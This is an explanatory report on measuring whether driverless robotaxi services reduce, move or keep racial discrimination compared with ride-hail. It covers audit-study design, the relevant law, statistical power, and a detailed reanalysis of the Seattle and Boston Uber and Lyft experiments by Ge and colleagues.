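# Measuring whether automated service agents reduce or relocate discrimination

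## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Taxi drivers in most American cities must carry anyone who hails them while they are working, but some have long driven past Black passengers. Cities find the duty hard to enforce because a driver who fails to stop leaves little trace. On ride-hail apps such as Uber and Lyft, drivers instead decide whom to carry by touching a phone. Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2016), in *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies*, asked whether the taxi driver's public refusal was disappearing or being replaced by a "screen swipe, made in private" with the same effect. They ran an audit study, a field experiment in which testers who differ in one trait ask for the same service. Over nearly 1,500 rides, they found longer waits for Black riders in Seattle and more cancellations for riders with Black-sounding names in Boston, so private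 refusals may have been replacing public ones.

The question is harder to answer for driverless taxis, which have no driver to refuse a trip after seeing the passenger or their name. The company still decides where the cars go, who may hold an account, what a trip costs and what kind of vehicle arrives. In 2016, Ge and colleagues wrote that drivers, not the app companies, chose where to drive and whom to pick up. Without drivers, the company makes those choices, and a study that measures only refusals will miss their other effects.

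A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Riders book it through an app, much as with Uber, and remote staff help when it gets stuck. The market research firm Berg Insight counted 6,500 robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025, with services concentrated in the United States, China and the Middle East (Malinga, 2026, *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*). Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By November 2026 it was running driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, by Potter's count in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It has about 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The best public ride counts come from California's regulator, which recorded 1,528,823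 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). For the whole country, MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026) gives more than 500,000 a week. Amazon's Zoox is much smaller and uses a purpose-built vehicle with no steering wheel. In July 2026 it won the first federal exemption to charge for rides in such a car, capped at 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

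### Treatment, impact and motive

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and the distinction is useful for measurement regardless of how the law treats it. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or disability. A taxi driver who sees a Black man hailing a cab and speeds up is a clear example. Disparate impact occurs when a rule ignores the trait but burdens one group more than others without adequate justification. The idea entered American law through employment in 1971, when the Supreme Court held that a neutral hiring practice can violate the Civil Rights Act if it disproportionately burdens a protected group and the employer cannot show that it relates to doing the job. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a requirement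 that new hires be recent college graduates, which excludes many older applicants without mentioning age.

An early example of possible disparate impact in ride-hail comes from press reports, cited by Ge and colleagues, that the apps excluded people without a credit card, who are more likely to be poor or to belong to a minority. Whether that counts as disparate impact depends on the second half of the definition, the justification. A company might argue that it needs a card to collect the fare and charge for damage, and a critic might answer that prepaid balances would work as well. A researcher can measure the burden, but assessing the justification requires an argument about the alternatives and their drawbacks. Opponents of disparate-impact law, including President Trump, complain that it presumes unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That complaint would be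 fair against anyone who considered only the burden, and it is a reason to report the size of a difference separately from any verdict on it.

A second distinction, independent of the first, concerns motive. Economists define prejudice as a dislike that someone will give up money to act on. For example, a driver on a slow night passes up a good fare because he does not want a Black passenger in his car. Statistical discrimination is the use of group averages to guess at an individual. Another driver has nothing against Black passengers but believes that their trips more often end in distant districts where he will find no return fare. He does not know this passenger's destination, so he goes by the average and drives on. His belief may be accurate or badly wrong. The passenger loses his ride in both cases, and both are disparate treatment.

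Telling the second driver the destination in advance might change his mind, but not the first driver's. Replacing the drivers with software should remove prejudice at the moment of pickup, because software has no dislikes. It is much less certain to remove statistical discrimination, because operators forecast demand and screen for fraud using averages, and a neighbourhood average can stand in for race without anyone intending it.

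### Seven channels

A channel is a point in the service at which two groups can come to be treated differently. There are seven, in roughly the order in which a rider meets them:

1. The service area is the mapped zone inside which the operator accepts trips, and it can change fast: in October 2026 Waymo set about adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, as Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported.
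2. The account is permission to ride at all, which can depend on a payment card, an identity check or simply a place in the queue, as in Santa Monica, where Zoox started with its own employees and planned a public waitlist after them, according to Hall (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*.
3. Matching is the step at which a request gets a car or fails to get one, and it is here that a human driver can decline or cancel.
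4. The wait is the time until the car arrives, which depends heavily on where the empty cars are.
5. The ride takes in everything between pickup and drop-off, including whether the passenger can get into the vehicle, which route it takes and how close to the door it stops.
6. The fare is the price of the trip, with its surcharges and discounts.
7. The sanction is whatever the company does to a rider afterwards, from a low rating or a cleaning charge to closing the account.

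Ge and colleagues had a shorter list because they were asking what a driver could do: avoid certain neighbourhoods, decline or cancel on certain passengers, give them low ratings, or take them by a worse route. All four fit within the seven. The longer list mostly adds company policies, such as who can open an account and how prices are set. Those policies existed in 2016 too, but the researchers had little reason to examine them in an experiment on drivers.

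A difference that begins in one channel may show up in the next. For example, Waymo's Premier membership is open by invitation only and gives "prioritized matching" for a monthly fee (Waymo 2026). If the invitations go to the heaviest users, and those users live mostly in richer districts, then a rule about accounts will appear in the data as a difference in waiting time. No published figures show who gets the invitations. Service area and waiting time also overlap, because a district can be inside the service area but seldom have a car nearby. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 per cent of their California miles with no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, so where the company sends its empty cars is a large decision. The public can see very little of that decision. Waymo's filing with the regulator lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, but the published version leaves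 out the number of trips in each.

### Fallen, moved, persisting or new

A gap is the difference between two groups in a measured outcome, such as the share of requests that drivers cancel or the minutes until pickup. To learn how automation changed a gap, a researcher needs the same measurement from a benchmark, the service the robotaxi is compared with. Ride-hail in the same city is the obvious benchmark, though some riders would otherwise take a street taxi or the bus.

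In an invented city, ride-hail drivers cancel 10 per cent of Black riders' requests and 4 per cent of white riders', a gap of six percentage points. Separately, 12 per cent of Black applicants and 7 per cent of white applicants fail to open an account, a gap of five points. Most of them fail because they lack a suitable card. A robotaxi company then arrives. It has no drivers to cancel requests, so the six-point gap falls to zero.

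The company has also copied the ride-hail firms' card rule, and the account gap, which automation neither caused nor removed, is still five points.

Suppose instead that the company worries that nobody in the car will see who gets in. It adds a strict identity check, more Black applicants fail it, and the account gap rises by four points to nine. In this report, relocation means that the same change in the service shrinks a gap at one channel and grows a gap at another. Here, removing the driver ended the cancellations and also prompted the identity check. The four points added to the account gap do not offset four of the six points removed from the cancellation gap, because someone without an account loses every later trip, while someone whose driver cancels usually gets the next car.

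The remaining possibility is that a new gap appears at a channel where the benchmark treated both groups alike, and no gap elsewhere shrinks for the same reason. Freeway access is a plausible example. Potter reported that in November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Human ride-hail drivers kept using freeways. If one group of riders lives further out and makes more trips that need a freeway, its robotaxi journeys are now slower relative to everyone else's because of a safety order unrelated to refusals. Nobody has published a measurement of this.

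"Persists" is easily mistaken for "moves", most often because nobody measured the earlier gap. Suppose a researcher tests the new service, finds no gap in cancellations but a clear one in accounts, and concludes that discrimination has shifted from the driver to the sign-up page. That conclusion requires a figure for the account gap under ride-hail, which often doesn't exist because everyone was studying drivers while drivers were refusing people. Looking at shares of the total gap can add to the confusion. In the invented city, the account gap was five points both before and after automation, but its share rose from five points of eleven, if one crudely adds the two gaps, to five of five.

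Ge and colleagues express both ideas, in similar terms, in a paper that considers replacing riders' names and photographs with numbers. In the introduction they warn that other channels of discrimination "would remain", above all the driver's freedom to choose where to drive. This is a claim about persistence, since drivers already had that freedom. In the abstract they warn that removing names "could introduce other pathways for unequal treatment", which is a claim about something new. Both may be right, but they need different evidence. To support the claim about persistence, it is enough to show that the other channel exists and is unequal. Showing that removing names opened a new pathway requires measurements from before and after, and some reason to think that this change caused both the fall in discrimination through one channel and the rise through another.

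The remedy differs too. If a gap has moved, the way the company automated the service caused it, and the company could redesign that part. If the gap has persisted, keeping robotaxis off the road would not help the people affected, because the services they already use have the same rule.

### The legal position in the United States

Refusing a passenger because of race is illegal under several laws. Most cities' taxi regulations forbid it, and the Civil Rights Act of 1866 gives everyone the same right to make a contract as white citizens have, which includes buying a ride from a private company. The 1866 act covers only intentional discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, such as public transit, and for decades federal agencies' Title VI regulations also covered disparate impact. In 2001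 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private citizens could not sue under those regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules. Claims Journal reported that in June 2026 the Transportation Department announced it was rescinding its own rules and would take no action on disparate-impact liability. *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July, and *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (KFF, 2026) describes a similar final rule at the health department. The government also has fewer lawyers to enforce the law against intentional discrimination. *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026) estimates that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost about 75 per cent of its attorneys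 between January 2025 and the spring of 2026. The loss of the disparate-impact rules matters more for robotaxi companies hired by transit agencies than for those that take no federal money, which Title VI never covered. Disability law is separate, and some of its duties apply regardless of intent. But a racial gap that arises unintentionally from a service map or a card requirement is now a matter for state and local law, if any law covers it.

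## Designing a paired test of how drivers treat passengers

Trip records alone seldom settle whether drivers treat Black and white passengers differently, because the two groups may also differ in where they live, when they travel and how they are rated. However many of these differences a researcher adjusts for, there could be others. Labour economists had the same problem with wage records, which is partly why they turned to field experiments, as Neumark (2018) recounts in *Experimental Research on Labor Market Discrimination*.

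An audit avoids the problem by supplying its own passengers. Its basic unit is the paired test, which consists of two requests that differ only in the trait under study. Few drivers will admit to passing anyone by, so asking them directly would not work. Gaddis (2018), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, gives that kind of reluctance as the main reason to run an audit. American courts also let organisations that run audits file discrimination claims based on the evidence they collect, according to Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

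### Choosing the trait and its signal

Researchers cannot assign race, but they can vary the signal of race that reaches the driver. The right signal depends on what drivers see in ordinary work. A street taxi driver sees a person at the kerb and never learns a name, so a test of hailing needs live testers of different apparent race. A ride-hail driver may see a name on a phone and only later a face, which allows a name-swap test, in which the name on the account or request is the only signal of race.

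Names vary in how clearly they signal race. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked survey respondents which race they associated with a series of names. Respondents were less likely to associate Jalen and Nia with Black people than DaShawn and Tanisha. Jalen and Nia are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. If some drivers don't recognise a name as Black, the test understates how differently drivers treat riders they take to be Black. For example, if drivers cancel on 10 per cent of riders they take to be Black and 5 per cent of riders they take to be white, but three in ten drivers read the chosen Black names as white, the Black-named accounts will have a cancellation rate of 8.5 per cent. The measured gap will then be 3.5 percentage points instead of five.

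The usual precaution is to test the names first. In a study of lawyers described in *An Email Experiment to Identify the Effect of Racial Discrimination* (2019), researchers used administrative records to estimate the odds that a person with a given name was Black or white, then ran two large online surveys to see whether people's impressions agreed. They chose six male and six female names. Researchers can now start from the public database described in *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names* (2023), which has ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names. However, Gaddis points out that most Black parents do not give their children racially distinctive first names, so even with well-chosen names, a name-swap test measures the treatment of a minority of Black riders.

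### Names also signal social class

A driver who sees the name "Tanisha" may infer the passenger's income as well as her race. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgements of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people. On average, respondents thought people with Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. Telling respondents that the person had an Ivy League degree narrowed the gap in perceived class but did not close it. The choice of Black names matters especially, because Gaddis (2023) found in *Signaling Class* that the class of the parents who typically use a name strongly affected how people read Black names but only slightly affected how they read white names. Johfre (2020) warns in *What Age Is in a Name?* that names can also suggest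 age.

It is less clear that these impressions affect behaviour. Survey respondents rated class because someone asked them to, and a driver with a few seconds to accept a trip may not think about it. In a large hiring experiment with 76 first names, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) reports no significant differences in employers' contact rates among names of the same race and sex, although such names vary a good deal in the class they suggest. Abel and Burger (2023), in *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, compared people who read the same name as belonging to different races and still found a penalty for seeming Black. So class probably does not explain all of a name effect, at least in hiring, though nobody has shown that the same holds for drivers.

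Whether this is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to measure, and Crabtree and colleagues describe two positions. On the first, if drivers avoid Black passengers because they assume those passengers are poor, that assumption is part of how racial discrimination works, and removing it would leave some of the discrimination unmeasured. On the second, the researcher wants the effect of race with perceived class held fixed, and so needs a design that varies the two signals independently. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) reanalyses an experiment of this kind, in which 96 Californian lawyers each received one email from a supposed client. The emails varied race, gender and income independently, giving eight versions. Lawyers answered 18 of the 48 emails with white names and 9 of the 48 with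 Black names, while the income signal made almost no difference, though 96 lawyers are too few to rule out a moderate income effect. A researcher could use the same design on a ride-hail app by combining each name with different pickup points, say a hotel entrance and a laundromat on the same block.

### Live testers and swapped names

A researcher can match live testers on age, build and dress, give them the same phone and script, and still miss some difference that drivers notice. Older hiring audits, which Heckman (1998) tabulated in *Detecting Discrimination*, suggest how much individual testers can matter. One pair of testers in Denver made 53 applications. Only the minority tester got the job in ten of them, and there were none in which only the white tester did. Another pair made 18 applications. Only the white tester got the job in five, and there were none in which only the minority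 tester did. Employers may have varied that much, but it is at least as likely that some testers interviewed better than their partners.

Testers can also produce the expected result without meaning to. The Urban Institute, which ran some of the best-known hiring audits, told its testers during training that discrimination was pervasive in the United States. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected in 1993 that this could have changed how the testers behaved in interviews. Similarly, a tester who expects taxis to pass him may raise his arm later or less firmly. It is therefore better to use many testers for a few trips each than two testers for hundreds, and to film each hail so that someone else can check how the tester raised his arm.

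A name-swap test removes nearly all of this variation between testers. One person can hold both accounts and alternate between them, so manner, clothing and punctuality cannot differ between the groups, though the app's terms may not permit an account in an invented name. Once the car arrives, however, the driver sees the tester, and a white tester travelling as "Jamal" gives conflicting indications of race. Name-swap tests therefore suit acceptance, cancellation and waiting time. Route, conversation, help with a bag and the rating afterwards need live testers whose appearance matches the account.

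### Routes, times and the log

In a hiring audit both testers can apply to the same employer, but a driver carries one party at a time, so paired taxi testers usually meet different drivers. Only randomisation over many pairs will balance the differences between those drivers. The researcher fixes a list of routes and times in advance and randomly assigns a tester or name to each slot. Two requests from one corner at the same moment compete for the nearest car, so it is better to space them a few minutes apart and randomise who goes first.

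Every other feature of a request should vary independently of the trait. If the accounts with Black names make most of the late-night requests, the test can't separate drivers' response to the name from their response to the hour. The résumé experiment in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) avoided that problem by drawing almost every characteristic of each application at random. Its researchers also spread their four applications to each employer over four to seven days to avoid detection, because employers who suspect a test may behave better than usual. Balfe, Button and colleagues, in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, argue that contacting the same target several times is especially risky when the signal is uncommon. A ride-hail driver will rarely meet the same tester twice, but the company has a record of every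 request and could spot a cluster of accounts traveling back and forth between the same corners.

The researcher needs to define outcomes before the first request. For example, if a driver accepts, parks three streets away and waits for the rider to give up, the researcher must have decided whether that counts as a cancellation, and after how many minutes. The log should separate the time from request to acceptance from the time between acceptance and arrival, because drivers may learn different things at each step. Abramova (2022), in *No matter what the name, we’re all the same*, cites work on Uber by Mejia and Parker in which showing drivers less about the rider eliminated bias at the request stage but not after they had accepted. The total wait alone wouldn't show at which stage a delay occurred. The log should also include failed requests, since leaving them out would discard the worst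 treatment.

The experimenter should name one outcome as the main one. Measuring seven outcomes gives seven chances of getting a positive result by luck, and the standard correction raises p-values sharply. In the lawyer experiment, the race effect had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if race had no effect. After Pashley and colleagues adjusted for the seven effects they estimated, the p-value was 0.29.

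### How many requests

Suppose drivers cancel on 10 per cent of requests from one group and 5 per cent from the other. The researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap (the test's power) and will accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a gap where none exists (the significance level). The number of requests needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

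Here $p_1$ is 0.10, $p_2$ is 0.05 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.075. The constant 1.96 comes from the significance level, allowing for a gap in either direction, and 0.842 comes from the power. The two terms in the bracket are 0.730 and 0.312. The square of their sum is 1.086, and dividing by 0.0025 gives 434.4, so the study needs 435 requests per group, or 870 in all. Pashley and colleagues' formula, which treats the variances slightly differently, gives about 432.

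The denominator is the square of the gap, so small gaps require many more requests. Detecting a difference between 10 and 8 per cent takes 3,213 requests per group. The weak names described earlier, which reduce 10 per cent to 8.5, raise the requirement from 435 to 806.

The formula also assumes that every request is independent, but requests by the same live tester are not. If each tester makes 20 requests, and differences between testers account for 2 per cent of the variation in outcomes, the sample must be 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38 times as large, or about 600 per group. Pairing reduces the sample needed, since two requests from the same street in the same hour tend to have similar outcomes. Ignoring that reduction gives a conservative estimate.

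### Reading the pairs

Each pair has four possible results: both testers get a ride, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. Heckman's table of hiring audits uses this layout, and the conclusion a reader draws from it depends heavily on which cells they look at. In Washington, both testers got the job in 40 of 241 paired applications, neither did in 141, only the white tester did in 46, and only the Black tester did in 14. Heckman added the first two figures, noted that employers had treated the testers alike in 75 per cent of cases, and wrote that only a "zealot" could find pervasive discrimination in such data.

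That reading gives a lot of weight to employers who hired nobody. White testers got 86 offers (36 per cent) and Black testers 54 (22 per cent). The pairs in which only one tester got an offer show unequal treatment, and a split as lopsided as 46 to 14 would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand tries. All five pairs of testers in Washington leaned the same way, so one charming tester cannot explain the gap. Chicago's 19 to 9 split is weaker evidence, since chance would produce one at least that uneven about 9 per cent of the time. In Denver the split was 7 to 12, in favour of the Black testers, which is a good reason to use a formula that allows for gaps in both directions.

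An average can also hide opposite effects. Park and Oh (2025) pooled 37 American audits of hiring by gender and found no significant gap overall, but the bias varied with the share of women in the occupation. Similarly, taxi drivers might favour one group downtown and another near the airport. Such comparisons are worth making if the researcher lists them beforehand and pays for the extra requests.

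### The Heckman and Siegelman objection

Heckman and Siegelman also made a deeper criticism, which applies even if the testers are identical in every way a researcher can control. An employer decides whether to interview someone by judging whether the person clears a bar. The researcher equalizes the qualities that matter on the résumé, but the employer has to guess at the rest. Suppose employers correctly believe that the unobserved part has the same average in both groups but a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. Everyone faces the same bar, 1 unit above the shared average.

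The bar is 1 unit above the average, which is one standard deviation for group A but only half of one for group B. If both groups are normally distributed, 16 per cent of group A pass and 31 per cent of group B. Group B does nearly twice as well in the audit, although employers apply the same standard to both groups and think neither better on average. If the bar is 1 unit below the average instead, 84 per cent of group A pass and 69 per cent of group B, so the audit appears to show favouritism towards group A. An audit could therefore show discrimination where there is none, or miss real discrimination, depending on where the bar falls. That depends on how strong the researcher made the résumés, which, as Heckman complained, audits rarely report.

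Neumark replied that a richer audit can measure the spread by sending out applicants of deliberately different quality and comparing how much the improvement helps each group. In the example, résumés better by half a unit would raise group A's pass rate from 16 to 31 per cent and group B's from 31 to 40. Measured in standard deviations, that is a gain of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so B's spread must be twice A's. The researcher can then calculate the bar each group faced. A's was one standard deviation of 1 unit and B's was half a standard deviation of 2 units, so both faced a bar of 1 unit and there was no discrimination. If both groups had passed at 16 per cent, a simple comparison of pass rates would have shown no discrimination, but the same calculation, with the same spreads, would put B's bar at 2 units, twice as high as A's.

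The correction assumes that employers decide by comparing perceived quality with a bar, that the unobserved part of quality follows a known distribution (Neumark uses the normal curve), and that employers value the improvement equally whichever group the applicant belongs to. The third assumption is the most doubtful. If employers discount a Black applicant's academic honours, the honours will look less effective for a reason unrelated to spread. Testing several kinds of improvement provides a partial check, because a difference in spread should shrink all their effects in the same proportion. In Neumark's simulations, violating this assumption did not make the estimates show discrimination that wasn't there, and it changed the size but not the direction of the estimates when discrimination was present.

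Neumark applied the method to an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan with 4,784 usable applications, in which the callback rate was about 3 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names. The correction strengthened the evidence of discrimination. Employers' lower valuation of Black applicants reduced their callback rate by an estimated 5 to 9 percentage points, but a wider spread among Black applicants partly concealed this. The standard error on that estimate was about 4 points, and the difference in spread was not statistically significant. The result therefore gives some reassurance that the original finding was not an artefact, but it is an imprecise estimate of the effect's size.

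### How far the objection applies to taxis

A driver deciding whether to stop resembles an employer who hires applicants above a minimum standard. The driver cannot see the destination, the tip or the chance of trouble, and may believe that these vary more in one group than another. Most drivers take most passengers, so their standard is low, which puts the group that seems less predictable at a disadvantage. A gap in stopping rates could therefore arise even among drivers who have no dislike of Black passengers and consider them equally good fares on average.

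But this would be a strange defence for a taxi driver, because a driver on duty usually isn't supposed to choose among passengers the way an employer chooses among applicants. Driving past someone because people of that race seem unpredictable is still disparate treatment, so in hailing the objection bears much more on why drivers discriminate than on whether they do. Neumark thought that the legal literature did not regard assumptions about how much a group varies as discriminatory, but he was writing about hiring. A researcher who cares about the reason can use his correction by varying something drivers value in a passenger, such as whether the person wears a business suit or waits in a hotel doorway.

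Fares are a safer outcome to measure, because the objection depends on a yes-or-no decision and Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes such as prices. Part of the problem still applies to waiting time, even though it looks continuous, because a long wait is often the result of several refusals.

### What an audit leaves out

Testers follow a schedule, while real passengers learn which corners are hopeless and stop trying, walk to a busier avenue, or take the bus. Heckman made a related point that job audits sample the average firm, while workers may end up at firms that do not discriminate. A person hailing a taxi has much less choice because they get whichever driver comes next, so the average driver is close to the one they actually face. Even so, a 5-point gap among testers is not the gap among actual riders. *The Unrealized Potential of Audits* (2025) observes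 that audits take gatekeepers as their unit of analysis, though the conclusions are often about whole groups of applicants. A researcher would need to know where and when Black riders travel to say how often they lose a trip.

A paired test also cannot show on its own why people are treated differently. IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies*, a recently updated review, notes that the method cannot attribute the result to employers' preferences alone. Researchers have tried to separate dislike of a group from guesses about its members by adding treatments, such as giving some decision-makers more information, but in his 2018 survey Neumark judged such tests not very convincing so far.

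An audit of ride requests also misses people who never make one because they have no card to open an account, live outside the service area or gave up on taxis years ago. The same review makes a similar criticism of hiring audits, which measure only the first stage and miss wages and promotions.

### Deceiving drivers and using their time

Drivers in an audit have not agreed to take part, and asking them first would ruin the test. The argument for deceiving them is that the behaviour matters, is often illegal and would disappear if drivers knew they were being watched. This argument is strongest when the burden on each person tested is small, so it is weaker for taxis than for hiring. An employer loses a few minutes reading a false résumé, while a driver who crosses town for a passenger who then cancels loses fuel and unpaid working time. If testers abandoned all 870 requests in the example,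 and each took up six minutes of a driver's time, drivers would lose 87 hours in total.

If researchers complete the trips and pay for them, with a tip, most of that time becomes ordinary paid work for the drivers. This raises the cost of the research, but cancelling the trips makes low-paid drivers fund it. Also, if researchers repeatedly cancel trips from accounts with Black-sounding names, drivers may learn that such riders are unreliable, which would give them a reason to discriminate.

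Drivers also need protection from the results. A single cancellation doesn't prove discrimination, since the driver may have had a flat tyre, but a company that received the raw log might suspend him for it. Researchers can publish rates, delete names and licence plates once they have checked the data, and avoid leaving bad ratings.

Some questions can be studied without deception. Abramova showed European respondents a series of hypothetical shared car journeys that differed in price, reviews, driving experience and the names of the driver and a fellow passenger, and asked which they would book. They were less willing to book when a man in the car had a Middle Eastern name, and she could express that penalty in money. Those respondents were choosing as passengers, but a researcher could offer drivers similar choices. Because the drivers would know they were in a study and would lose nothing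 by answering generously, a gap in their answers would be informative, but the absence of one would be weak evidence that they treat passengers equally on the road.

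## The Seattle and Boston experiments on Uber and Lyft

In Seattle, Ge and colleagues sent out testers of different races. The results left them unsure what drivers were doing, so in Boston they had the same person travel under two names. They found longer waits in Seattle and more cancellations in Boston, and the two findings are harder to reconcile than they seem.

### Live testers in Seattle

For six weeks in August and September 2015, eight University of Washington students travelled around Seattle by UberX (Uber's basic service), Lyft, street taxi and Flywheel, an app that summons ordinary taxis. Two were Black women, two Black men, two white women and two white men. The researchers drew up seven routes that started and ended at the campus. Each consisted of short trips, with stops in neighbourhoods that differed in income, density and racial make-up. A schedule set the race and sex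 of the tester for each route and day. All trips took place on weekday evenings after rush hour.

The testers carried identical phones and took screenshots on each trip just before the request, just after a driver accepted, when the car arrived and at drop-off. The screenshots showed how long acceptance, pickup and the ride each took. The first also captured the app's estimate of the wait, so the researchers could compare it with the actual wait. The estimates were similar for Black and white testers, which suggests that the schedule had balanced places and times across testers reasonably well.

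Three weeks into the fieldwork, one of the Black male testers had to leave, and a replacement took over his phone and accounts with a new profile photo. Testers could also switch to another service if surge pricing was very high or if drivers cancelled repeatedly. Switching after cancellations is more worrying, because it could remove some of the worst treatment from the data.

The students logged 581 trips booked through the apps. After accepting, UberX drivers took an average of 316 seconds to reach Black testers and 240 seconds to reach white testers, a raw difference of 32 per cent. Ge and colleagues put the difference at 29 to 35 per cent, but those figures are coefficients from a regression of the logarithm of the wait. A coefficient of 0.29 means a wait 34 per cent longer ($e^{0.29} = 1.34$), and the largest coefficient, 0.36, means one 43 per cent longer.

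The standard error on the 0.29 estimate is 0.09, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 12 to 59 per cent. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats about 186 trips as independent when they were all requested from the same eight phones. By the earlier formula for repeated requests, the interval would include zero if lasting differences between testers accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in waits, but the real share is unknown. As a check, the researchers matched trips that testers of the same sex took close together in time and place, and the UberX gap remained. However, this matching does not remove other differences between the testers.

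Lyft drivers took 284 seconds on average to reach testers of either race. The researchers say in one place that this result is too imprecise to support any conclusion, and in another that it is precise enough to rule out a gap as large as UberX's. The second claim is right, because none of their three Lyft estimates is compatible with waits more than about 19 per cent longer for Black testers.

Acceptance times are harder to interpret. Black testers waited longer for a driver to accept on both UberX (29 seconds against 21) and Lyft (23 against 19), but UberX drivers could not see a passenger's name or photo until they had accepted. Perhaps some drivers accepted and cancelled so fast that the tester never noticed. Or perhaps, as Ge and colleagues suggested, the Black testers took their screenshots a second or two later. They doubted this because they had seen no such difference on Flywheel,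 but their own regression does show one, of 0.27, once it adjusts for route and neighbourhood. Slower screenshots could easily explain a gap of a few seconds on all three apps, but not the 76-second gap in UberX pickups.

UberX rides also took about 8 per cent longer for Black testers, over about the same average distance. One innocent explanation is that drivers who expected a white passenger took longer to spot a Black one at the kerb, after the app had started timing the ride. The same delay could account for part of the longer pickup time. Lyft drivers had a photo from the start, so they knew whom to look for.

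### Thirty-six street hails

At certain downtown stops, the testers hailed taxis from the street instead of using an app, and counted the empty ones that passed. The first taxi stopped for white testers nearly 60 per cent of the time and for Black testers less than 20 per cent of the time. White testers never saw more than four go by, while Black testers saw six or seven in a fifth of their attempts.

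This is the largest gap in the study, and it comes from the smallest sample, 36 hails. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries, so luck is a poor explanation. Differences between the testers are a better one, since each made only four or five hails on average and nobody filmed how they raised their arms. The hails are also weak evidence on whether apps treat Black passengers better than taxis do, because a count of passing taxis can't be compared directly with a wait in seconds. "We aren't taking a stand on which system is better or worse," Knittel said in MIT Sloan's *New study shows a pattern of racial discrimination by drivers* (2016).

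### Two names in Boston

Ge and colleagues had not expected drivers to accept a trip and then cancel it, so they gave the Seattle testers no clear instructions about recording cancellations. Some testers recorded them, but others may not have. Drivers lost little or nothing by cancelling, and they discussed the tactic openly online. In one forum thread quoted in *The Roots of Bias on Uber* (2018), a driver whose rating had fallen after a bad experience with passengers from the Black Entertainment Television awards decided to cancel on any group of Black men. Other drivers replied that they had had good experiences with Black passengers.

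The Boston experiment, which ran from November 2015 to March 2016, was designed to detect this. The researchers recruited eight students whom a driver could take for either Black or white. They gave each student a pair of false names, such as Hakim and Brendan or Keisha and Anne, with a separate phone for each name. (The published list gives only one name, Laurie, for the eighth student.) Comparing each student's results under the two names removes the differences between testers that weaken the Seattle results. The students travelled five new routes, entered full street addresses to keep pickup points fixed, and watched for cancellations.

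The students soon met drivers who accepted a trip and then stayed where they were or drove the other way. The researchers set a 20-minute limit, after which the student cancelled and recorded a "de facto" cancellation by the driver. Drivers cancelled 57 of the 911 requests outright and another nine de facto. The de facto category also includes drivers who started the trip without the passenger.

| Share of requests cancelled | UberX, Black name | UberX, white name | Lyft, Black name | Lyft, white name |
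|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.1% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| Men | 11.2% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Women | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |

UberX drivers cancelled about twice as often on riders using Black-sounding names as on riders using white-sounding names. The 451 UberX requests were split roughly evenly between the two groups, so there were about 23 cancellations against 11, and the study's best-known result depends on about a dozen extra cancellations. The difference is 5.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5 and a confidence interval from just above zero to about ten points.

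The gap looks larger for men (6.7 points) than for women (3.0), but the difference between the two figures is about as large as the standard error on the men's figure alone. These results therefore don't show that Black women were safe from cancellation.

The evidence about location is stronger. In areas of low population density, a Black man's name raised the cancellation rate by 15.7 percentage points more than it did elsewhere, where it made almost no difference. The researchers ran other regressions too, but this estimate is nearly three times its standard error and would remain significant after a correction for a dozen comparisons. They suggest that drivers who want to avoid Black passengers choose to work in these areas. Another possible explanation is that drivers there have further to go for each pickup, which gives them more time to look at the name and more to gain by cancelling.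 The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

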